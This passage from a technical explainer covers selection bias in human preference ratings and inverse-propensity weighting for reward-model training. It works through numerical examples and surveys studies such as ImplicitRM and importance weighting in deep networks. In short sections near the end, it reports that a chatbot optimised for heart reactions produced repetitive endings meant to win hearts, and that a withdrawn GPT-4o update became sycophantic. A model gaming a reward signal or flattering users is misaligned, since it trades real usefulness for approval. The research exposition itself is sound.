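weighted share − pool share = Cov(r, p) / mean(r)

where p is the share of people who prefer the more detailed answer. If π̂ is the same for every pair, this is the formula for the unweighted bias from earlier. Errors do no harm to the share if they are unrelated to preferences.

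The table shows what happens in the running example when the developer leaves length out of the classifier, halves the probability for long pairs, or uses 2% instead of 5% for short pairs.

| Estimated π, short / long | Weights | Share preferring detail | Learned reward gap | Long pairs' share of the weight | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 50% (correct) | 20 / 2 | 64.0% | +0.575 | 20% | 10,000 |
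| 14% / 14% (length omitted) | 7.1 / 7.1 | 48.6% | −0.057 | 71% | 10,000 |
| 5% / 25% | 20 / 4 | 60.0% | +0.405 | 33% | 12,000 |
| 2% / 50% | 50 / 2 | 67.3% | +0.721 | 9% | 22,000 |

Omitting length does by far the most damage, because weighting then has no effect. With either of the other two errors, the result is still much closer to the truth than it would be without weighting. A 3-percentage-point error in the probability for short pairs moves the result by 3.3 points, while a 25-point error for long pairs moves it by only 4. Accuracy matters most for small probabilities because the weight depends on the reciprocal of the probability. Lowering a probability from 50% to 47% would raise the weight only from 2 to 2.13.

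Underestimating the probability for short pairs also overcorrects, so the weighted share ends up above the pool's 64%. Weights that move the result in the expected direction may therefore still move it by the wrong amount.

### Why estimates can beat the true probabilities

In the earlier case where 420 short pairs got labels instead of the expected 400, Hájek weighting with the true probability of 5% gave a share of 64.2%. If the developer instead uses the observed rate, 420 / 8,000 = 5.25%, each short pair gets a weight of 19.05. The short pairs then count as exactly 8,000, and the share is 64%. Estimated probabilities correct the total weight for each kind of pair, rather than just the overall total as Hájek weighting does.

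*Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) explains that weights computed from the observed rates have an advantage over the true weights because they cancel chance imbalances exactly, while the true weights leave those imbalances in the estimate as extra noise.

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, work through a case close to this one. They want the average of an outcome Y that they observe for only some people, there is one yes-or-no feature X, and everyone has a known 50% chance of being observed. In large samples, N times the variance of the estimate is

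- with estimated probabilities: 2 E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])
- with true probabilities: the same, plus E[E[Y | X]²]

The first expression is also the lowest variance that any regular estimator can achieve in this problem. With the preferences and pool proportions of the running example, the two expressions equal 0.446 and 0.870, so using the true probabilities nearly doubles the variance. Most of the difference comes from Horvitz–Thompson weighting, however, because Hájek weighting with the true probabilities would give 0.461.

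With the original selection probabilities of 5% and 50%, using estimated probabilities lowers the standard deviation only slightly relative to Hájek, from 1.82 to 1.80 percentage points. The reduction is larger when preferences differ more between kinds of pairs. If people preferred detail in 90% of short pairs and 10% of long ones, the standard deviation would fall from 1.36 to 1.18 points.

Hirano and colleagues see the known probabilities as extra information that the true-weights estimator ignores. If a developer knows that 5% of short pairs should have labels and finds that 5.25% do, the labelled sample has too many short pairs. They also cite work by Wooldridge that extends the result to weighted M-estimators, which minimise an average loss, as reward-model training does. They suggest using the true probabilities, when known, as the leading term in the model that estimates them. A developer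 with a sampling log can do this, for example, by starting from the logged odds and adjusting them to fit the data.

Observed rates are easy to calculate with two kinds of pairs, but with many features a developer usually needs a formula such as logistic regression. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* notes that such a formula may not cancel the imbalances exactly, in which case some of the advantage of using observed rates is lost.

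Su, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, study logistic regression with d features and n observations. They assume that the logistic model is correct and that no probability is too close to 0 or 1. They show that estimated probabilities give a smaller variance than the true ones, without a dominating bias, only when n is at least of the order of d². With fewer observations, estimating the coefficients introduces a bias that can outweigh the random error. They derive a correction for this bias that lowers the requirement to about d^1.5. Both are orders of magnitude with unknown constants, but they show how quickly the demand for data grows:

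| Features in the propensity model | d² | d^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 (as in LLaMA 7B) | 16.8 million | 262,000 |

A pool of 10,000 pairs could be enough to fit a propensity model with a few dozen features, but probably not one that uses every feature a language model extracts from the text.

*On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (Herren and Hahn, 2023) calculates exact finite-sample variances when the features take only a few values. The results mostly agree that estimated probabilities do better than true ones in ordinary inverse-propensity weighting. The paper also describes a modified estimator for which knowing the true probabilities can improve precision, so logging them can still help with variance as well as bias.

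### Checking balance and calibration

Correct weights should make the labelled pairs resemble the pool in every recorded feature. *Revisiting the propensity score's central role* (2022) describes weighting as creating copies of under-represented cases until group membership no longer depends on the features. The developer can check this balance without preference labels by comparing each feature's weighted average among the labelled pairs with its unweighted average over the pool.

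In the running example, long pairs make up 20% of the pool. The table of errors above shows that they would have 33% of the weight if the developer halved their probability, and 9% if the probability for short pairs was too low. The developer could detect either error by comparing these shares with 20%. A second check is whether the weights sum to roughly the size of the pool. With the correct probabilities, the sum has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 390, so a sum of 12,000 is very unlikely to be chance.

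Calibration means that among pairs with an estimated probability of 5%, about 5% have labels. To test it, developers can take pairs outside the classifier's training data, group them by estimated probability, and count the labels in each group. If 1,000 pairs have an estimate of 2%, about 20 of them should have labels, and finding 50 would show that the estimate is far too low. The lowest group matters most and is the hardest to check. With 1,000 pairs and an estimate of 0.1%, developers would expect one label, so finding none or three would prove little.

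A classifier can pass the calibration test and still be useless. The one that omits length gives every pair a probability of 14%, and 14% of the pairs have labels, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its weights also sum to exactly 10,000. A balance check on length would reveal the problem if the developer recorded length. Checking balance is therefore worthwhile for features that the classifier does not use, and for combinations of features, such as long answers about medicine. Neither test can detect selection that depends on the preferences themselves.

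### Accurate probabilities, but a large remaining bias

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, where Hájek weighting removed 23% or 34% of a selection gap, illustrates that last problem. The researchers gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3. They changed one intermediate value in each and counted the model as faithful if its new answer was correct. It was faithful on 50.7% of all the problems but on 58.1% of the 515 it had originally solved.

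*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* estimates the chance of solving a problem from the number of steps that the researchers could edit. The simpler version is a logistic formula:

P(solved) = σ(0.954 − 0.181 × number of steps)

The formula predicts that the model solves 68% of one-step problems and 26% of eleven-step ones, but the true figures are 75% and 30%. Weights from this formula give a faithfulness score of 56.4%. Using the observed rate for each number of steps removes these errors and lowers the score to 55.5%, so the better propensity model helped by only about one percentage point.

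Most of the gap occurs among problems with the same number of steps. The model was faithful on 41.5% of all eight-step problems, but on 50% of the 44 it had solved. All 44 get the same weight, so weighting cannot change their average. The study does not identify the cause of the remaining difference.

The usual warning signs were absent. The logistic weights never exceeded 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. With the observed rates, weighting made the solved problems match the full set exactly in number of steps. The researchers could measure the remaining gap of nearly 5 points only because they had also tested the model on the problems it got wrong.

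## What if people choose what to rate because of how good it is?

Weights based on recorded features cannot correct for selection that depends on the preference itself. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with identical recorded features, and people prefer the more detailed answer in 600 of them. Users rate a pair 30% of the time if they prefer the more detailed answer and 10% of the time otherwise. The developer then receives 180 ratings for the more detailed answer and 40 for the other, so the more detailed answer wins 82% of the ratings instead of 60%. Weighting leaves this share unchanged because every rating gets the same weight.

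All 1,000 pairs have the same inputs to the propensity model, and 220 of them have ratings, so the model gives every pair a selection probability of 22%. Every rating then gets a weight of 4.5. Equal weights cancel, so the weighted share is still 82%.

### How far the reward gap moves

Let p be the true share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair. Let a be the chance of a rating from someone who prefers the first answer, and b the chance of a rating from someone who prefers the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the first answer among the rated pairs are

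(p × a) / ((1 − p) × b)

Taking logs gives

learned reward gap = true reward gap + ln(a / b)

In the example, the true gap is 0.405 and the shift is ln 3 = 1.099, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.504. The shift depends only on the ratio of the two response rates, so rates of 3% and 1% would cause the same shift as 30% and 10%. Collecting more ratings would not reduce the shift.

The filter that keeps only unanimous verdicts is a special case. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. If one annotator votes for A, the probability that two others agree is 0.6² = 0.36. If the first vote is for B, it is 0.4² = 0.16. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.25, and its log is 0.811, twice the true gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The filter adds this 0.811 to the true gap, which triples it.

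The effects of some response habits cancel out. Suppose users respond 30% of the time when they prefer the answer on the left and 10% when they prefer the one on the right. If the site places the answers at random, users respond 20% of the time on average, whichever answer they prefer. The ratio of response rates is then 1, so the learned gap is correct. But if users respond more often when the winning answer has a certain property, such as detail or warmth, the reward model learns the resulting shift as an extra reward for that property.

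### Many explanations for the same ratings

Weighting would work if the developer knew both response rates. Each rating for the more detailed answer would get a weight of 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3, and each rating against it a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. The 180 and 40 ratings would then count as 600 and 400, which restores the 60%.

The ratings are not enough to determine these rates, because every row of the table would produce 180 ratings for the more detailed answer and 40 against it.

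| True share preferring detail | Response rate if detail wins | Response rate if detail loses |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 82% | 22% | 22% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% |

Inverse-propensity weighting based on recorded features always gives the result in the third row, where the two rates are equal. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same problem for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as two equations with three unknowns. The developer knows how many ratings there are and how many are positive, but needs to find the true quality and two response rates.

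### What a limit on the ratio can establish

A developer who cannot measure the ratio may still be willing to limit it. If a / b lies between 1/Γ and Γ, then

learned gap − ln Γ ≤ true gap ≤ learned gap + ln Γ

The table applies this to the 82% in the example.

| Γ | Possible reward gap | Possible share preferring detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 to 1.91 | 75% to 87% |
| 2 | 0.81 to 2.20 | 69% to 90% |
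| 3 | 0.41 to 2.60 | 60% to 93% |
| 5 | −0.11 to 3.11 | 47% to 96% |

The direction of the preference is certain only if Γ is smaller than the odds among the ratings, here 180 / 40 = 4.5. A much smaller difference in response rates could explain a narrow majority. If the more detailed answer wins 55% of the ratings, response rates of 11% among people who prefer it and 9% among people who prefer the other answer would account for the whole lead.

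Without a limit on the ratio, the developer knows only that the more detailed answer won in 18% of all pairs and lost in 4%. Either answer could have won in the other 78%, so the true share is between 18% and 96%. At a response rate below 1%, as with the thumbs on Cider Chat, almost any share is possible.

Limits on the ratio can be combined with ordinary weights, so that the weights correct for length and the limits allow for selection that length does not explain. In the earlier version of the 10,000-pair pool where ignorability failed, the more detailed answer won 80% of the labelled short pairs instead of 70%, and 40% of the long ones. With Γ = 2, the true share could be 67% to 89% for short pairs and 25% to 57% for long ones. Weighting these ranges by the pool's proportions of short and long pairs gives 58% to 83% overall. This range contains the true 64%, whereas the weighted estimate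 alone was 72%.

Choosing Γ requires information from outside the ratings, for example from following up a random sample of people who did not respond.

### A simulation with known answers

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how well several methods recover a chatbot's average quality from thumbs ratings. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four completions, and counted a completion as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. 62.5% of the completions met this standard. They used an algorithm to group the prompts into 18 topics, and dropped nearly half of the completions because their prompts didn't fit any topic.

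They then simulated users who rate only some completions. In each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn between 2% and 12%. For dissatisfied users, the researchers multiplied this rate by a factor drawn separately for each topic, between 1 and a maximum that they varied. Users always rated honestly, so there was no label bias.

The inverse-propensity estimate used each topic's number of ratings divided by its number of completions as the selection probability. This is the same as averaging the topics' thumbs-up shares, weighted by their number of completions. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share, in percentage points. The last column gives the error for a Bayesian model that also uses assumptions about response rates.

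| Maximum factor for dissatisfied users | Unweighted | Weighted by topic | With assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

With a maximum of 1, selection depends only on the topic, and weighting removes nearly all of the error. With a maximum of 10, the unweighted estimate is 26% and the weighted one is 38%, both far below the true 62.5%. Weighting removes about a third of the error because topics with especially vocal dissatisfied users are no longer overweighted, but it cannot change the share of thumbs-up within a topic.

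If every topic had a true share of 62.5%, the log-ratio formula predicts that weighted estimates would on average be 13, 27 and 35 points too low in the last three rows. These are close to the reported errors of 12, 25 and 31 points.

### Why assumptions about response rates help

The Bayesian model in the last column uses priors, which are probability distributions for which values are plausible before seeing the data. One prior centres satisfied users' response rate on 7%, with a typical range of 4% to 11%. The other centres the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates on 2.5, with a typical range of 1.4 to 4.6. This second prior is a softer version of the limit Γ, because it favours some ratios without ruling out the rest. The model has no informative prior on quality.

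With a maximum factor of 10, this model estimated quality at 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, and the interval contained the true value every time, though it was typically 40 points wide. A simpler Bayesian model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, gave intervals about 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true value.

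The two models predicted the observed ratings about equally well, so a developer choosing by predictive fit would have little reason to prefer the better one. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing correction methods on synthetic data, where the truth is known.

In this test the priors were close to the truth. The simulator drew satisfied users' response rates evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the centre of the prior. In the run with a maximum factor of 10, about 4.4% of the completions got a thumbs-up, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62% without further modelling. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the prior on the ratio was wrong, and the model did worse than using no correction.

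A real developer would need another source for the priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using the counts on an ordinary analytics dashboard. If 5% of completions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, they provisionally assume that half of the completions are satisfactory. That would mean satisfied users respond 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%.

They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to cover other plausible levels of quality. But the central estimate still equals the starting assumption, since 5% / 10% = 50%. If they had assumed 70%, the same counts would have given 70%.

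The method is more useful for tracking changes. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gets a thumbs-up on 6% of completions and a thumbs-down on 8%. If the response rates are still 10% and 20%, the satisfactory share has risen from 50% to 60%. The size of the increase still depends on the first guess.

### Average quality and reward models

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate average quality and do not train a reward model. The same ratings could harm a reward model much less, because policy training compares completions of the same prompt. In their simulation, response rates depend on the prompt's topic and on whether the user is satisfied, so the log-odds of a thumbs-up shift by the same amount for all four completions. The differences in log-odds between completions therefore stay correct. A reward model flexible enough to learn a separate level for each topic could rank the completions correctly,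 even though the same ratings put average quality 25 points too low.

Han and colleagues deliberately created this kind of shift by raising the share of their training data made up of messages with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%. This adds about 4.7 to every message's log-odds of a heart but does not change how the messages rank.

Selective rating distorts the reward model when the ratio of response rates between users who like an answer and users who don't differs between completions of the same prompt. Suppose 60% of users like a warm answer and 60% like a plain one. Users who like the warm answer rate it 30% of the time, and the response rate is 10% in all other cases. The warm answer then gets 82% thumbs-up and the plain one 60%, so a reward model learns a gap of ln 3 between two equally good answers.

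### When unrated outputs count as bad ones

Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method that trains a reward model on feedback such as copying an answer. It addresses the problem that users may have either liked or disliked an answer they did not copy.

The method sorts completions into four groups according to whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act. Suppose 60% of users like an answer and 30% are inclined to copy answers they like:

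| | Inclined to act (30%) | Not inclined to act (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer (60%) | 18%, copied | 42%, not copied |
| Dislikes the answer (40%) | 12%, not copied | 28%, not copied |

In total, 82% of users do not copy the answer, and 42 / 82 = 51% of them like it. A model that counts every uncopied answer as disliked would learn that 18% of users like it. ImplicitRM would instead count each uncopied answer as 51% liked and 49% disliked.

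To estimate such percentages, Wang and colleagues train two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts the chance p that a user likes the answer, and the other predicts the chance e that the user is inclined to act. In each training step, the current predictions give the chance that an uncopied answer was liked,

p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

and both networks then train on the resulting group probabilities.

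Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if these group probabilities are correct. But the feedback shows only how often users copy an answer, which is the product pe. A rate of 18% could mean that 60% like the answer and 30% of those copy it, or that 90% like it and 20% of those copy it. Unless further assumptions separate the two factors, the networks can fit the feedback perfectly and still estimate the preference incorrectly.

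The proof also assumes that, for a given prompt and completion, whether a person acts on the completion is independent of whether they like it, so selection is ignorable given the text. ImplicitRM is therefore designed for missing negative feedback. Its guarantee does not cover the example at the start of this section, where people with different preferences respond to the same kind of pair at different rates.

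### How weighting did in the ImplicitRM experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known ratings: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose ratings measure how harmful answers are. They split the ratings at the median into positive and negative preferences. Simulated users always acted on positive preferences and acted on negative ones half the time. The researchers then randomly hid or revealed some positive preferences to adjust the share that showed up as feedback.

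A negative preference leaves no feedback whether or not the user acts, so the second response rate doesn't affect the data. As described, the simulation gives every completion with a positive preference the same chance of showing feedback. It tests how well methods handle missing negatives, but not how well they handle long or warm answers getting more feedback than equally good ones.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explains. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. The doubly robust method combines weights with predicted labels.

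| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, no feedback counted as negative | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting did worse than the unweighted method on HelpSteer and slightly better on the other two datasets. But Wang and colleagues adapted weighting by treating completions without feedback as negatives, so the comparison does not test weighting alone. Many of these negative labels are wrong, and weights designed to correct for which completions get labelled do not fix wrong labels.

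Two of the weighting results also appear to contain a mistake. R² can be calculated from the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the variance of the test labels, and nearly all the other rows in the paper are consistent with this calculation. For weighting, the reported RMSEs imply an R² of about 0.20 on UltraFeedback and 0.70 on PKU-SafeRLHF, well above the printed values. If the RMSEs are right, weighting helped more than slightly on these datasets.

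R² is also a limited measure of reward models because it penalises predictions at the wrong level even if their order is right. Suppose users like one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and 30% of those who like an answer copy it. An unweighted model would predict 18% and 12%. It would score poorly on R² but still rank the answers correctly.

Training a policy tests a reward model more directly. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and had another language model judge its safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the policy scored 0.838 with the unweighted reward model and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. They did not test plain inverse-propensity weighting here, so it is unclear how much of the improvement weighting could have achieved.

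ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than the unweighted model's when 10% of the positive preferences appeared as feedback, but only 0.10 higher at 90%. Hearts and thumbs are much rarer than 10%, and the experiments did not test rates that low.

### Ratings in deployed chatbots

When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, the version with the strongest incentive received 28% more of them in a live test. Strong optimisation also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can prompt a heart without making the answer more useful.

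Their reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This supports using the model to predict reactions, but it does not measure the satisfaction of users who didn't react. Han and colleagues also compared hearts with whether users were still active in their second week, which they could observe even for people who never reacted. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. Hearts therefore carry some information about satisfaction, although the users who give them may differ in other ways.

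Another Meta team relied less on voluntary reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and written comments, but kept only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two signals to select examples for fine-tuning, and call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

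Whether a user continues is recorded for every answer, so this signal does not depend on who chooses to leave a rating. But it measures engagement, and a user may stop because the answer solved the problem. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared answers in conversations that the company had selected. Users therefore do not choose which answers get a label, though the company's sampling can still be uneven.

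OpenAI believes the thumbs ratings and other changes in its withdrawn GPT-4o update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests with a small number of users looked positive, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The user tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so any selection in the ratings could have affected both training and pre-release testing.

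OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither account gives the response rates of pleased and displeased users, so outsiders cannot calculate the shift ln(a / b) for agreeable answers.

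## Do the weights change what a large neural reward model learns?

Weights change what a large network learns early in training, but the effect fades if training continues until the network fits every label. Training for most reward models probably stops before that point, so the weights should still matter, though there is little direct evidence.

The one-parameter model in the running example cannot fit both short and long pairs, so the weights determine which kind it fits better. A network that reads the full text may be able to fit both. In 120 of the 400 labelled short pairs, people rejected the more detailed answer. A big enough network can memorise those 120 pairs from their wording and still predict the other 280 correctly. Once it fits every label, a weight of 20 only multiplies a loss already close to zero.

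### Why the effect fades

The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so a network that fits every label can keep lowering it by making its scores larger. If the chosen answer leads by a large margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as a lead that is 2.3 points smaller, and training compensates by widening the lead by about 2.3 points. This matters when leads are 2 or 3 points, but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds.

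Suppose a reward model has one parameter for detail and one for warmth, and is trained on only two labelled pairs. In the first pair, which has a weight of 10, the chosen answer has one more unit of detail. In the second, which has a weight of 1, the chosen answer has one more unit of warmth. If both parameters start at zero and training takes very small steps, each parameter θ satisfies θ + e^θ = 1 + wt, where w is the weight of its pair and t is the training time.

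| Training time t | Detail (weight 10) | Warmth (weight 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 4.57 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.51 | 9.21 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 13.82 | 1.17 |

Suppose the weighted model scores two answers, one with one extra unit of detail and the other with 1.4 extra units of warmth. At t = 100 it scores the detailed answer higher, by 6.90 to 6.40. At t = 10,000 it scores the warm answer higher, by 12.89 to 11.51. Without weights the two parameters would always be equal and the warm answer would score higher throughout, so long training has given the weighted model the same ranking as the unweighted one.

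The ratio eventually approaches 1, its value at the maximum-margin solution, where the parameters make the smallest lead as large as possible for their overall size. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot change this solution. Giving an example a weight of 10 is equivalent to putting ten copies of it in the dataset, and extra copies do not move the boundary with the widest margin. Drawing heavily weighted pairs more often also amounts to copying them, so resampling approaches the same solution.

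### Experiments with image classifiers

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and measured the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. Early in training, this share followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share had no clear relation to the weights.

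They also flipped 5% of the labels, so that no rule based on the images' content could fit every label. The weights still had no meaningful effect in the end, because the network memorised the flipped labels too.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. It stops the scores from growing without limit, so the 2.3-point shift stays noticeable. Byrd and Lipton consider this unsatisfactory because the strength of the weighting then depends on a penalty that developers set for other reasons. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. In a larger network, some effect remained after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

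Removing some images from one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. In the running example, a developer could randomly discard 900 of the 1,000 labelled long pairs, leaving 400 short and 100 long pairs, which would match the pool's proportions without any weights. The effective sample size would fall only moderately, from 610 with weights to 500.

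In one experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights still had an effect at the usual stopping point.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weight ratios of up to 128 to 1. The effect of the weights disappeared by about epoch 230. The L2 penalty again restored some of it, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs.

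Most of these experiments weighted the classes the network had to predict. Under selective labelling, the weights depend instead on the kind of input. Vo tried a version of this by training a network to separate animals from vehicles on data with the wrong mix of cats and dogs, and of cars and trucks. Validation accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights, and with the right mix. The network had learned almost nothing that carried over to new images, so the test provides little evidence about weighting.

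### What the theory adds

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear models on separable data, any bounded weights lead to the same maximum-margin solution. Up to a constant, the distance from that solution after t steps is at most

(ln n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, M is the limit on the weights and γ* is the widest possible margin. The KL term measures how far the weights w are from p*, an ideal set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Because the bound shrinks with the logarithm of t, the number of training steps, halving it requires squaring t, for example from 1,000 to a million. The weights can therefore matter for a long time, even on data that a model can fit perfectly.

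Xu and colleagues also covered data that a linear model cannot fully separate. They split it into a separable part and a part with unavoidable errors. On the second part, the weights permanently determine the solution, as they do for the one-parameter model in the running example.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the logistic loss, not the size of the network. They replace its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. In the example with detail and warmth, the ratio of the two parameters would then settle at the cube root of 10, or 2.15, instead of 1. A ratio of 10 would require weights of 1,000 and 1. This fits their finding that, in a simplified problem with one common and one rare class, the test error with cubed weights approaches zero as the sample grows, whereas the maximum-margin solution has an error of at least 1/8.

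On image datasets, classifiers trained with their loss had up to 9% higher test accuracy than those trained with the weighted standard loss. The drawback for reward models is that the scores would no longer estimate the log-odds of a preference, which Bradley–Terry requires them to do.

Weights can also speed up learning about rare examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same end point, and a feature of the common classes takes about 1/√R as long to learn as one of the rare classes, where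 R is the ratio of common to rare class size. If reward models behave similarly, one trained briefly without weights would learn more about the preferences in long pairs, which are over-represented among the labels, than about those in short pairs.

### Weights in active learning

When an algorithm selects pairs one at a time and never repeats a pair, the selection probabilities change after every draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If the pool has N pairs and M of them will get labels, the weight of the m-th pair is

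v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

where q is the chance of drawing that pair from those that remain. If every remaining pair has the same chance, all the weights equal 1. With 1,400 labels from a pool of 10,000, a first draw that had ten times the average chance gets a weight of 0.23, and one that had half the average chance gets 1.86. The weights move towards 1 as labels cover more of the pool.

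In linear regression on curved data, these weights gave a lower test error. A straight line could not fit all the points, and without the weights, the unusual points that the algorithm preferred pulled it away from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible parameter settings, to classify digits using about 80,000 parameters. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without increasing its variance, but the trained network had slightly worse test loss and accuracy. Training on images of clothing gave similar or slightly worse results.

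They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Active learning selects hard examples, which makes the average loss look too high, while overfitting makes the training loss too low. Removing only the first bias can increase the total error.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on networks that adapt their depth to the amount of data and so overfit less. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped these networks. Across repeated runs on small regression datasets, the weights made almost no difference to the test loss.

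Murray and colleagues suggest that added variance offsets the gain from removing bias. They also argue that overfitting is a form of variance, so it adds to the total error and cannot cancel a bias. Their test is not decisive, because their argument requires overfitting bias to have been smaller than selection bias in these networks, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was. The cancellation account is also incomplete, because the biases affect learning only if they differ between parameter settings. Adding a constant to the training loss does not change where its minimum is.

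Farquhar and colleagues still recommend the weights for testing a finished model. Its parameters are fixed, so it cannot adapt to the test labels and make the weights irrelevant. A developer can therefore use selection weights to measure a reward model's loss on held-out pairs, however large the network is.

### Which case do reward models resemble?

Reward models have much noisier labels than the image classifiers. In the running example, if length is the only thing that affects preferences, the best possible model agrees with 280 of the 400 short labels and 600 of the 1,000 long ones, or 63% overall. A training accuracy of 95% would mean that the network had memorised individual pairs and that the weights were losing their effect. With real data the best possible accuracy is unknown, but a large gap between accuracy on training pairs and on held-out pairs suggests the same problem.

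Developers also tend to train reward models for only one or a few epochs, to avoid overfitting. During the first epoch every pair is new to the network, so the network cannot have memorised its label. If the weights are correct and the developer has normalised them once over the whole dataset, the average update follows the gradient of the pool loss. The effect of the weights can fade only when the network returns to pairs it has already fitted.

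Inverse-propensity weights help most if the network is misspecified or if training stops before the network has learned much about the rarer pairs. If the network can learn the right preferences without the weights, they only add noise.

Some developers freeze the language model and train only a small head on top, as ImplicitRM does. Whether a linear head can fit every label perfectly depends mainly on the ratio of features to labels. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features and the running example has 1,400 labels, so a linear head could normally fit them all, and the effect of the propensity weights would fade with long training. With 100,000 noisy labels, the ratio is 0.04 and the head cannot fit every label.

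Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the range between these extremes for image classifiers with a retrained last layer. They found that weighting still works there, but that the usual weights are too weak. For a squared loss and a simple model of the data, the weight that equalises the error rates of a rare and a common class is

r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

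where p is the rare class's share of the labels, r is the size of the common class divided by that of the rare one, and δ is the number of features per label. If the rare class has 20% of the labels, r is 4. With one feature for every five labels, the best weight is 7. At δ = 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises the errors.

In their model, weighting also gave lower error than discarding examples of the common class, so discarding long pairs may be a poor choice for a developer who trains only a head. The formula does not apply directly to short and long pairs, because it is for classes that the model predicts.

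### Weighted training of language models

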